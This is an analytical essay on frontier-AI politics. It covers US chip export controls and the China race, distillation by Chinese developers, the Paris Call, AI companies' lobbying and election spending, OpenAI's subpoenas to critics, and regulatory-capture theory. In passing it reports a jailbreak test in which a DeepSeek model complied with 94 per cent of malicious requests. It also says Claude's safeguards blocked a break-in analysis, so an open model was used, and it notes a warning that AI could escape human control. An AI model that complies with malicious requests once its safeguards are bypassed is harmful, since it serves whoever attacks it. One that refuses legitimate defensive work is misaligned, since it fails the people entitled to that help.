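In April 2025 Anthropic told the Commerce Department that the time for export controls was "now—not later", because it expected powerful AI by 2027. That December the company's head of national security policy told senators that chips and chipmaking tools were the most important of the factors under American control that could let China catch up (Chhabra, 2025).

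Nvidia loses a sale whenever the government rules out a Chinese customer, whereas Anthropic buys computing power and gains if fewer buyers compete for it. Supporters of chip sales to China also argue that they serve the national interest, because Chinese developers who can buy American chips will buy fewer from Huawei, leaving it less money to improve its chips.

After Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months, the administration agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. If each chip had a top speed of 10^15 operations per second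 and ran at 40 per cent of that speed, together they could perform about 3 × 10^27 operations in 100 days, which is 30 times California's threshold for a frontier model.

None of the chips had shipped by that date, and Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, Beijing had avoided the H200 to develop its own industry. The approval has therefore barely changed the balance of computing power so far. Beijing's reluctance also weakens the case for sales, because American chips cannot keep Chinese developers dependent if their government prefers that they buy Huawei's.

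American export law covered the sale of chips but not remote rental, so Chinese companies could also get computing power by renting. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their leading models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. In September 2026, Amodei asked the US government to crack down on such access, and on 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on remote access.

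By then both parties wanted stricter laws. Huang had resigned on 12 November amid revelations about his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. US officials suspected the former executive of working for Chinese intelligence. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang 11 days later, after Trump lobbied the directors. The episode gave momentum to an effort to add chip provisions to the fiscal 2027 defence bill, using language from the proposed AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security, MATCH and BLADE Acts. Under the revised OVERWATCH Act, Chinese customers could neither buy the most advanced chips nor use them remotely, and the ban would have no end date. The Republican speaker of the House and the Democratic leader both supported including chip restrictions in the final bill.

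In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei had endorsed OVERWATCH and MATCH as a good first step. OpenAI was close to that position by then. In its June blueprint, it asked Congress to strengthen export controls and close known loopholes, and called American leadership in computing power "a frontier safety strategy".

### Whether a lead in chips buys time for safety

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, makes the fullest case for that idea. It starts from the claim that computing power largely determines how capable a developer's models can be. Some of the best evidence comes from Chinese executives. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes a Tencent vice-president who called limited computing resources the company's most severe problem, and DeepSeek's chief executive, who said money had never been the problem but chip bans were. Brookings,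 however, describes how the chip shortage has pushed Chinese developers to make their models more efficient. Anthropic answers that finding better algorithms also takes computing power, since a developer with more chips can run more experiments.

The case also depends on the size of the American lead. Anthropic cites a forecast that Nvidia's chips would supply 25 times as much computing power as Huawei's in 2026 and 50 times as much in 2027. But this compares only two companies, leaving out the chips that Chinese developers import, smuggle or rent and those that Google and Amazon make. Another study that Anthropic cites estimates that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened its export controls. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put the existing ratio at about ten to one.

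Converting that into time requires a guess about how quickly algorithms improve. If the computing power needed for a given capability halves every year, as Amodei estimated in 2023, a developer with one-eleventh of the chips would be about three and a half years behind. If it falls tenfold a year, the developer would be about one year behind. Lehane gave the tenfold figure in 2025 for the cost of using a model, but training costs may fall at a different rate.

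The actual gap was much smaller. In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead. It blamed the narrow gap on smuggling, the use of foreign data centres and the copying of American models, and thought that stopping these could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months. Another explanation is that a Chinese developer can train a rival model without as many chips as the whole American industry, which uses many of its chips to serve customers. If that accounts for much of the narrow gap, tighter controls would gain less time than Anthropic expects.

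The claim that a longer lead would make AI safer is the least certain step in the argument. Anthropic argues that a close race would tempt companies to skip safety tests and make governments afraid to regulate. It adds that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety results by 2025. When CAISI used a common method of getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, also calls for a longer lead, to gain time for managing risks and more leverage in negotiations. If a country slows down for four months, a six-month lead shrinks to two months, while an 18-month lead shrinks to 14.

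Anthropic's closest competitors are American, and the companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Even with a two-year lead over China, Anthropic could not wait six months unless OpenAI and Google waited too. Export controls can therefore make a slowdown less dangerous, but only a domestic agreement or law would bring one about. Otherwise, American companies could use the extra time to race one another. Amodei also wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", which conflicts with slowing down because any domestic slowdown uses up part of that lead. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he accepts that the size of the lead limits how much development can be slowed.

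Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks why we should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh manufacturing, energy and alliances. Amodei himself warns in his essay that AI could escape human control. Anthropic can reply that a careful developer needs to be ahead to have any choice about when to stop, but this assumes that the leader would be careful.

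### Chinese chipmaking and commercial interest

Critics of the controls argue that they push China to build its own chip industry. China has narrowed the gap with American AI models despite the restrictions, and Xi Jinping is spending heavily to make the country self-sufficient. Anthropic points out that Beijing launched its main industrial policies for chips years before the controls. The controls may still have strengthened that effort, because Chinese chipmakers have guaranteed customers when they face no American competition.

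Whether the controls are worth this drawback depends on when the most dangerous AI arrives. Controls might, for example, hold China back for five years but leave it with better chips after that than it would otherwise have had. They will have worked if dangerous systems arrive within those five years, but if the systems take fifteen years, the United States may face a stronger competitor just as they arrive. Anthropic wants the controls now because it expects such systems soon.

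China can also retaliate. It supplies the rare earths used in precision-guided missiles and drones, as well as many components of American data centres. NDTV reported in September that China had guaranteed flows of rare earths under a truce with Trump, which gave Washington a reason to hold back.

The suspicion that Anthropic wants to hold back its competitors has some basis. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra said American hardware should not help Chinese data centres either to reach the frontier "or to compete with U.S. companies". Chinese models are often cheaper than Anthropic's. Restrictions on exporting model weights would hardly affect Anthropic, because it keeps its weights private, but could hurt Meta.

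Yet in September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving businesses anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by companies based in China. A firm that cared only about revenue would have kept selling to them for as long as the law allowed. Nvidia's commercial interest in ending the export controls is at least as strong as Anthropic's in keeping them, so their motives are not enough to determine which company is right.

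### Distillation

To distil a model, a developer collects its answers to many questions and trains another model to give similar answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Anthropic complains that Chinese developers open thousands of fraudulent accounts to distil American models. If 10,000 accounts each collected 100 answers a day, they would have 30 million after a month, and each account might look like an ordinary busy user.

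OpenAI, Google and the Frontier Model Forum have also condemned the practice. Anthropic's paper *2028* asked lawmakers to make clear that distillation attacks are illegal, punish the companies responsible, and make it easier for American developers to share technical information about attacks with each other and the government. OpenAI asked for a broader legal assurance that developers could share intelligence about threats. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill on distillation, and American security agencies accused Chinese companies of copying on an "industrial scale". But by mid-September the administration had not sanctioned any of the companies it accused.

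The complaint is in tension with OpenAI's position on copyright. Lehane defended training on other people's works by arguing that a model learns patterns from them and creates something new, and a Chinese developer could defend training on ChatGPT's answers in much the same way. The American companies have a weaker case against the training itself than against the fake accounts and broken contracts, which a law limited to fraud would address. If Congress instead banned all training on another model's answers without permission, American start-ups would need permission too, and the largest developers could refuse it.

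Heavy reliance on distillation would also make a Chinese lead less likely. A company that improves by copying American models can stay close behind them, but it needs other methods to overtake them. If American developers slowed down, such a company would have less to copy. Anthropic's evidence that Chinese developers depend on distillation is therefore evidence that a short American slowdown would shrink the lead less than critics fear.

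### Coordination with China and the Paris Call

In June 2026 Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment among themselves and deny them to adversaries. Members would also coordinate their safety rules and help defend one another. Other countries could join by meeting the coalition's standards, and ideally the whole world eventually would.

The last step of Amodei's September plan added talks with authoritarian governments outside the coalition, though he warned that their compliance would be hard to check. He acknowledged that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). In the same essay he asked Washington to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from China.

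In response to the second request, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. The commerce ministry took the essay as a sign that the United States wants to dominate AI (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese observer of technology policy, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Trump also attacked the essay, calling efforts to slow AI down a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead.

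Anthropic thinks talks are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead, because the lead would give it more influence over AI safety in China and leverage over Beijing. The history of arms control gives this view only limited support. Amodei mentioned the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, but the United States and the Soviet Union reached their first agreement in 1972, when their nuclear forces were roughly comparable. A country that is far behind may want to catch up before it accepts limits that would keep it behind. Lorenzo Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, drew a different lesson from the same talks. He accepted that the case for export controls might be sound, but thought Amodei should have stressed the dangers both countries share instead of describing China as a "grave danger".

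Any agreement would also need a way to detect cheating. If China promised not to train models above a certain size, American officials would have to know roughly how many chips it had and how it was using them. The Institute for Progress recommends using the existing talks between the two governments to prepare such checks and write joint guidelines on rapid gains in capability. This work could begin without either side relaxing its export policy or accepting a slowdown.

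OpenAI wants the United States to lead. Its June blueprint describes the country as particularly well placed to shape global rules because its government has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no company can match. Under this plan, democracies would adopt compatible safety frameworks and share information about serious incidents. The existing network of national AI safety institutes would develop common ways to measure recursive self-improvement and, over time, to check whether countries were applying agreed safeguards. Common measurements would also be useful in talks with China, but Beijing would have little reason to adopt rules written by democracies under American leadership.

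France launched the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. Its signatories included six countries, among them France and Canada, and ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

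The Paris Call demands less of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft than the EU's code of practice, which they had signed in 2025 and which gives them two to fifteen days to report a serious incident. Google signed that code too, so its absence from the call does not show that it rejects international commitments in general. Meta signed neither. The absence of the American and Chinese governments matters more, because they have authority over nearly all the leading developers and neither has agreed to enforce anything in the call.

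## Lobbying budgets and election spending

Frontier developers pay lobbyists to argue for their positions. Since 2025, some of them and their executives have also put large sums into election campaigns. US law requires companies and campaign groups to report much of this spending, but the two kinds are recorded separately, and each set of records has its own gaps.

### What a federal lobbying report contains

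On 20 July 2026 Anthropic filed a *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June. Filers must report the quarter's spending to the nearest $10,000, their accounting method, the bills and subjects discussed, the parts of government contacted, and the lobbyists' names. Anthropic named seven lobbyists, who contacted both chambers of Congress, the White House, and the Commerce and Treasury Departments. They discussed bills on chip exports, military AI, children's safety and jobs, among other subjects. Some had recently held government posts. According to LegiList, a database of filings, one was a White House liaison to the Senate until January 2025, and another had been chief of staff to two members of Congress.

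Companies do not have to state on the form how much they spent on each bill or which side they took, but their public statements sometimes make their side clear. Amodei had publicly endorsed two of the export bills on Anthropic's list, the AI OVERWATCH and MATCH Acts, so the company's lobbyists presumably supported them. The list does not include the Great American AI Act, the preemption draft that two members of Congress published that June. If Anthropic's lobbyists discussed it, they reported it under a general heading such as "Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards".

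Federal reports also leave out campaign donations and most lobbying of state governments, which keep their own registers. The lack of state lobbying data is a large omission for AI, because the states passed the main American safety laws. An executive who spends less than a fifth of their working time for the company on lobbying does not have to register as a lobbyist, so a chief executive can meet congressional leaders without being named on the form.

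### What the companies spent

The figures below are in millions of dollars.

| Company | One quarter of 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.26 | 1.76 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.53 |
| Anthropic | At least 0.05 | 0.72 | 3.13 | 3.53 | 2.11 |
| Google | 3.0 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 9.4 | Under 5.9 |
| Meta | 5.1 | 24.4 | 26.3 | 13.1 | 5.9 |
| Microsoft | 2.3 | 10.3 | 10.1 | 5.6 | At least 2 |
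| Nvidia | Not listed | 0.64 | 4.9 | 2.6 | 2.15 |

The 2023 figures are for the third quarter and come from Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023), except OpenAI's, which is for the fourth quarter. OpenAI's figures up to 2025 come from Ithildin, an unofficial collection of records. From 2024, the figures for Google and Microsoft follow the campaign group Issue One, which counts all the subsidiaries of Google's parent company, Alphabet. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* uses a narrower count and puts Alphabet's 2025 total at $13.1 million. The 2024 figures for Google and Microsoft are estimates, worked back from the yearly changes Raw Story reported.

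The latest-quarter entries for Google and Microsoft give only limits on their spending. Google's is an upper limit, since *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta's $5.9 million was the most of any big technology company. Microsoft has spent at least $2 million in every quarter since 2021, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (UA.News, 2026).

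Some published totals are higher. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), put the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million for the third quarter of 2026 and about $37 million since the start of 2024. The companies' own reports for the quarter add up to $5.79 million, and the table's figures since 2024 add up to about $28 million.

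Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the difference to accounting, because Nvidia used a definition of lobbying from tax law and the other two used the one in the lobbying act. The different definitions make the companies hard to compare, but they can't explain why POGO's total is higher than the sum of the three companies' reports. POGO may have added reports from the outside firms the companies hired. This could count the same money twice, because a company's own total should already include what it pays those firms.

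The lobbying totals for Google, Meta and Microsoft cover subjects besides AI. In the second quarter of 2026 Meta's lobbyists worked on children's safety, privacy, AI transparency and energy, among other issues, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Meta's disclosure form does not show how much of the $6 million it spent that quarter went to AI. Nearly all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's lobbying concerns AI or the data centres and power it needs. Most of Nvidia's probably does too, although the company also lobbies on 6G networks and quantum computing.

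Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* roughly estimates that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google spending the most. Much of the rest came from outside the technology industry. Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI* counted more than 3,500 people who lobbied on AI that year, and software and services companies accounted for only 30 per cent of them.

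Anthropic's lobbying budget has grown fastest over the longest period, from $100,000 in the first quarter of 2024 to more than $2 million in the third quarter of 2026. The company has spent more than OpenAI since the start of 2025 while publicly asking for stricter rules, so a rising budget doesn't show that a company is fighting regulation. Anthropic's lobbying and the money spent on the 2026 elections are both hard to reconcile with the claim, made to POGO by Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

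### Leading the Future

Leading the Future, the largest super PAC devoted to the AI industry's interests, started in August 2025. Like any super PAC, it cannot legally coordinate with the candidates it supports. It copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent heavily in the 2024 elections, and the two share a strategist. Its main committee passes money to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. A fourth committee, Building the Future, began advertising for candidates who favour data centres in mid-October 2026.

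The network wants a single federal framework to override stricter state rules. Its affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, urged Congress to adopt the White House's March 2026 framework, which called for preemption, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry’s*. Voters may not learn this from the advertisements. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported that the group planned to talk about subjects such as immigration and economic opportunity, even if that meant not mentioning AI.

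Citation Needed's tracker *Leading the Future* puts the amount raised by the network's committees at $80.8 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, in two equal payments. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each in September 2025. The AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000.

Leading the Future itself has announced larger sums. It told NOTUS that its network, including its nonprofits, had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 alone. The difference could include unpaid pledges and gifts to Build American AI, which doesn't have to name its donors, but outsiders can't tell how much of each.

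Spending figures also differ. According to Citation Needed, the network spent $37.3 million on advertising and other efforts for or against named candidates, while NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* puts its total spending at $54 million or more. The network spent half of the $37.3 million supporting Republicans and 28 per cent supporting Democrats. It spent the other 22 per cent opposing Democrats, and almost all of that was against one candidate, Alex Bores.

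### Public First and Meta's committees

Public First Action and its affiliated super PACs support candidates who want more government oversight of AI. Anthropic pledged $20 million to the group in February 2026 and later gave more. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that the group raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. That would make Anthropic's contribution about $40 million, seven times what it spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of the year.

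Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, so the groups asking for stricter rules had at least as much money as their opponents. But their funding was also not fully transparent, because Public First Action is a nonprofit and does not have to name all its donors. The public depends partly on what the group and Anthropic choose to disclose.

In April 2026, Anthropic also set up a conventional political action committee, which can give limited amounts of money directly to candidates. Employees fund it through voluntary contributions of up to $5,000 a year each, and it gives to both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Google's parent company and Microsoft have had such committees for years.

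Meta concentrated its election spending on the states. It announced $20 million for a super PAC in California and $45 million for another, the American Technology Excellence Project, which works in several states. This makes sense for a company worried about regulation, since state legislatures have passed far more AI laws than Congress, and $1 million has more effect in a state assembly race than in a US Senate race. Unlike Leading the Future's largest donors, Meta gave the money in its own name, so the committees clearly serve the company's policy.

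### Alex Bores's campaign in New York

Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. In 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. The district is so heavily Democratic that the primary winner was almost certain to win the seat.

Leading the Future made him its first target. Think Big had spent $118,350 against him by December 2025, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*. The network's leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, accused him of promoting politically motivated laws that would hold back the whole country in AI, not just his state. Think Big's spending against him reached $5.7 million by June and eventually totaled $8.2 million.

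Some of the advertisements tied Bores to the immigration agency ICE through his former employer, the data company Palantir, which worked for the agency. Bores said he had left Palantir because of that work. Joe Lonsdale, one of the network's donors, co-founded Palantir. The network opposed Bores because of his AI law, but its strategists evidently thought that Democratic voters in Manhattan would care more about immigration raids.

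Public First spent $15 million to support Bores, nearly twice as much as Think Big spent against him. He lost the primary on 23 June and blamed AI "oligarchs", Scripps News reported. Fortune (2026) called the contest the only race so far in which the two sides of the AI industry had fought each other.

Leading the Future could claim credit for Bores's defeat, but there is no way to know how the primary would have gone without Think Big's $8.2 million. Bores had other well-known opponents, and his side had more outside money. Negative advertising may be more effective per dollar than positive advertising, or voters may have preferred someone else. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Fortune it was too early to call either side's strategy a complete success or failure.

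The campaign also hurt the network. It mobilised advocates of AI safety, and many OpenAI employees objected to Brockman's support for the group. He then dropped a planned second donation of $25 million, three times what Think Big had spent against Bores. In October Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesman that he would not give again.

### The results in November

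Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 had won when NDTV Profit published its count, with two races not yet called. Public First backed 17, of whom 10 won. These win rates, 85 and 59 per cent, are weak evidence of which group had more influence, because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats. A group that backed 40 candidates who each had a 97 per cent chance of winning, and eight who each had an even chance, would expect about 43 winners even if it spent nothing.

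The close races are more informative. Most of Leading the Future's candidates in them lost, according to a WIRED report summarised in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Its most expensive loss was in South Carolina, where it spent $5.2 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) notes that Trump had carried the state by 18 points. But Republicans lost in many places that November, so these defeats may reflect the national swing more than voters' views of AI money.

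Public First could claim House wins by Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety bills, and Manny Rutinel, who helped create Colorado's AI law. It had given $3 million to a committee backing Wiener, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. It also supported several Republicans who lost. The national swing toward Democrats helped Public First's Democratic candidates and hurt the Republicans backed by Leading the Future.

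Both networks had put most of their money into the primaries. An Intercept analysis, cited in HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), found that they spent $50.7 million there and only 5 per cent of their direct spending on contested general-election races. Primaries draw fewer voters, many of whom know little about the candidates, so advertising can matter more. The Intercept argued that the networks pulled back once they saw how unpopular AI and data centres had become. Leading the Future still had $31 million in July, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), so it could have continued.

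Winning candidates don't always do what their donors want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida, and Donalds then supported state AI rules that the network's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who received about $1.1 million in support, called for federal guardrails on AI.

The money might also influence politicians who never face a hostile advertisement. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, told WIRED that Leading the Future wanted to intimidate lawmakers into avoiding AI safety altogether. Election filings would not show that a legislator had dropped a bill for fear of being targeted as Bores was. The threat probably weakened after November, when two-thirds of voters in an exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good.

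Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation would need 60 votes in the Senate. This threshold helps the network block a federal safety law and helps its opponents block a federal law that overrides state laws. If neither side can pass a bill, those state laws stay in force.

### Whose position a donation represents

Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) described Leading the Future as affiliated with OpenAI and called three of its winning candidates "pro-OpenAI". OpenAI says that Brockman makes his political donations in a personal capacity and that the company does not fund super PACs. Citation Needed's list of donors is consistent with this, since it names the Brockmans and not OpenAI. However, a separate ranking on the site attributes their $25 million to the company.

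There are good reasons not to treat OpenAI and the network as completely separate. Brockman is OpenAI's president and co-founder, his wealth depends largely on the company, and the network's main goal of one national framework is close to what OpenAI has requested since March 2025. Legislators contacted by OpenAI's lobbyists are also likely to remember who paid for the advertisements against Bores.

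The donation is a poor guide, though, to the company's position on particular laws. OpenAI welcomed the RAISE Act after Governor Hochul signed it, while Think Big was attacking the act's sponsor. OpenAI also endorsed an Illinois law with compulsory audits. The employees' protest and Brockman's decision to withhold the second $25 million suggest disagreement inside OpenAI, rather than a division of labour in which the company supports moderate laws in public and its president pays to defeat the people who write stricter ones.

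Elon Musk's spending shows why an executive's donations should not automatically be treated as company policy. Musk, who controls xAI, put more than $445 million into the 2026 elections, more than eight times what Leading the Future spent, according to NDTV Profit's figures. Little of that money had any obvious connection with AI law, and Musk had endorsed SB 1047 and Hassabis's plan for mandatory testing while supporting politicians who opposed such rules.

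Anthropic's donation to Public First is better evidence of a company's position because Anthropic gave the money itself and publicly explained why. But the donation doesn't make Anthropic responsible for each candidate the group chose, or prove that the company would support every bill those candidates write. Public First spent $15 million to help Bores, who lost and four months later criticized Anthropic's own draft bill.

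### OpenAI's subpoenas to advocacy groups

In 2025 OpenAI served subpoenas, legal demands for documents, on several nonprofit groups that had criticised it. The subpoenas were part of the lawsuit Musk had brought to stop the company from restructuring. One of the groups was Encode, which was then campaigning for California's SB 53.

That October, Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had delivered a subpoena to his home while he was having dinner with his wife. According to Calvin, OpenAI demanded his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. He said Musk did not fund Encode, and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics while the legislature was debating the bill. Tyler Johnston, who runs a small watchdog group called the Midas Project, said OpenAI had demanded records of the group's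 contacts with journalists and congressional offices about the restructuring.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on X that OpenAI wanted to know who funded Encode and whether it had coordinated with Musk, because Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side in the case. He called subpoenas a normal part of litigation and said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 but had asked for it to fit with other rules.

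Kwon's explanation justifies some of the requests to Encode, since a company can reasonably ask whether its opponent in court is paying a group that has intervened on his behalf. It is a much weaker justification for requesting messages about SB 53, because the bill had no clear connection to whether OpenAI could restructure. It is also weaker for the Midas Project, which had not joined Musk's case. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly expressed discomfort with the subpoenas. Whatever OpenAI intended, a large company can absorb the legal costs of such a dispute far more easily than a nonprofit with a few employees, and OpenAI's lobbying reports do not include those costs.

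## Explanations for the gap between stated risks and advocacy

Amodei, Altman and Hassabis signed a 2023 statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each opposed or tried to soften at least one law meant to prevent AI catastrophes. Observers offer six main explanations for this gap. More than one can be true of the same company, but they lead to different expectations about which policies it will support.

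| Explanation | What the company should support | What it should resist |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere concern | Binding rules for every developer, even costly ones | Rules it thinks do little for safety |
| Regulatory capture | Rules that rivals find harder to meet, or weak rules that replace strong ones | Rules that hurt it more than its rivals |
| Avoiding liability | Audits, disclosure and legal shields | New grounds for lawsuits |
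| Fear of political misuse | Precise criteria and court review | Wide discretion for officials |
| Bargaining | The strongest bill it thinks can pass | Bills it expects to fail |
| Internal disagreement | Different things, depending on who speaks | Different things, depending on who speaks |

### Capture and rivals' costs

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because the state can keep out new competitors in ways that no company can. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new trunk airlines in 40 years.

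Wei, Ezell and colleagues later widened the idea of capture in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, defining it as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. By that definition, successfully lobbying for a harmfully weak law is capture just as much as getting a law to exclude rivals, but persuading legislators to fix a bad clause is not.

Another economist, Bruce Yandle, described coalitions of "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers benefited because the bans closed their legal competitors for the day. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* applies the phrase to the calls for slower AI development. The Baptists were sincere, though, and the ban could still have been a good law even though bootleggers profited from it. An AI developer can also support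 a rule for moral reasons and profit from it.

In the 1980s, Steven Salop and David Scheffman developed a related theory about raising rivals' costs. A company can gain from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its competitors' costs more. Compliance costs can have this effect when they are fixed, meaning they do not grow with a company's sales.

### A $10 million compliance bill

Suppose that testing, audits and reports cost every covered developer $10 million a year.

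| Annual revenue | Cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | $10 million | 0.03% |
| $600 million | $10 million | 1.7% |
| $50 million, with no exemption | $10 million | 20% |
| $50 million, exempt below $500 million | Nothing | 0% |

The $600 million company bears a burden 50 times as heavy, relative to its revenue, as the $30 billion one. An exemption below $500 million, like the one for most duties in California's SB 53, removes the start-up's burden and gives it a small advantage over both larger companies.

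The exemption moves the problem to companies just above the threshold. If a developer's profit before compliance costs is 10 per cent of revenue, it earns $49.9 million on revenue of $499 million. At $501 million it pays the $10 million compliance cost, and its profit falls to $40.1 million. It needs revenue of $599 million to earn $49.9 million again, so it has a reason to stay small or sell itself to a larger company.

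Legislators can soften this by adding duties in stages. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the newsletter amuseonx, points out that the FRONTIER Act would do so. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and be audited each year on whether they followed it. Only the very largest would also need a licensed assessor to judge whether the framework was good enough.

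Finally, the newsletter warns that there may be too few assessors. If only a few organisations hold licences, a company that has just become very large may have to wait behind established customers. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, study the assessor market each year, but the study itself would not reduce waiting times.

Exemptions also don't prevent agreements among the companies above the threshold. According to The American Conservative, Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, proposed government-backed trade associations during the Great Depression to keep prices high. His plan let firms with at least 50 employees coordinate and exempted smaller ones from the paperwork.

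Compliance costs are a weaker barrier to entry for developers of frontier models. One expert told Wei and colleagues that the idea of regulatory barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply" to billion-dollar training runs. A $10 million compliance bill would add 1 per cent to the cost of a $1 billion run. The same bill would matter more to companies that sell smaller models, which compete with the frontier developers for some customers.

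### The case from Cohere and open-model developers

Cohere, a Canadian company, sells AI systems to banks, telecommunications companies and defence ministries. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them. He compares the proposed outside evaluators to credit-rating agencies in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published the day after Amodei's September essay. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission gave three agencies an official status without publishing the criteria for earning it. The agencies collected their fees from the companies whose bonds they rated. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis.

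Gomez also objected to Amodei's request to loosen antitrust rules for safety work. *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reports that he wanted the public and governments to find the solutions, in consultation with industry. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, is more critical. He thinks some large companies exaggerate existential risk to win rules that lock out smaller competitors.

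Developers of open models have a further complaint, because they cannot recall weights that others have downloaded. In July 2026 nearly every large AI company, including OpenAI and Google, signed a letter supporting open-weight models, but Anthropic did not, according to BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*. Amodei agreed with the letter that such models widen access and strengthen competition. Open models can also help with defence. The American Conservative reports that Hugging Face used one, GLM, to analyse the July break-in because Claude's safeguards blocked the work.

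A partial reply is that the rules can exempt smaller companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that frontier AI laws should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. The history of the credit rating agencies is a good reason to publish the criteria for evaluators and to stop developers from choosing their own evaluators, but it is not a reason to abandon outside evaluation. Gomez prefers rules written by governments, which is also close to what Amodei has asked of Congress, apart from the antitrust waiver.

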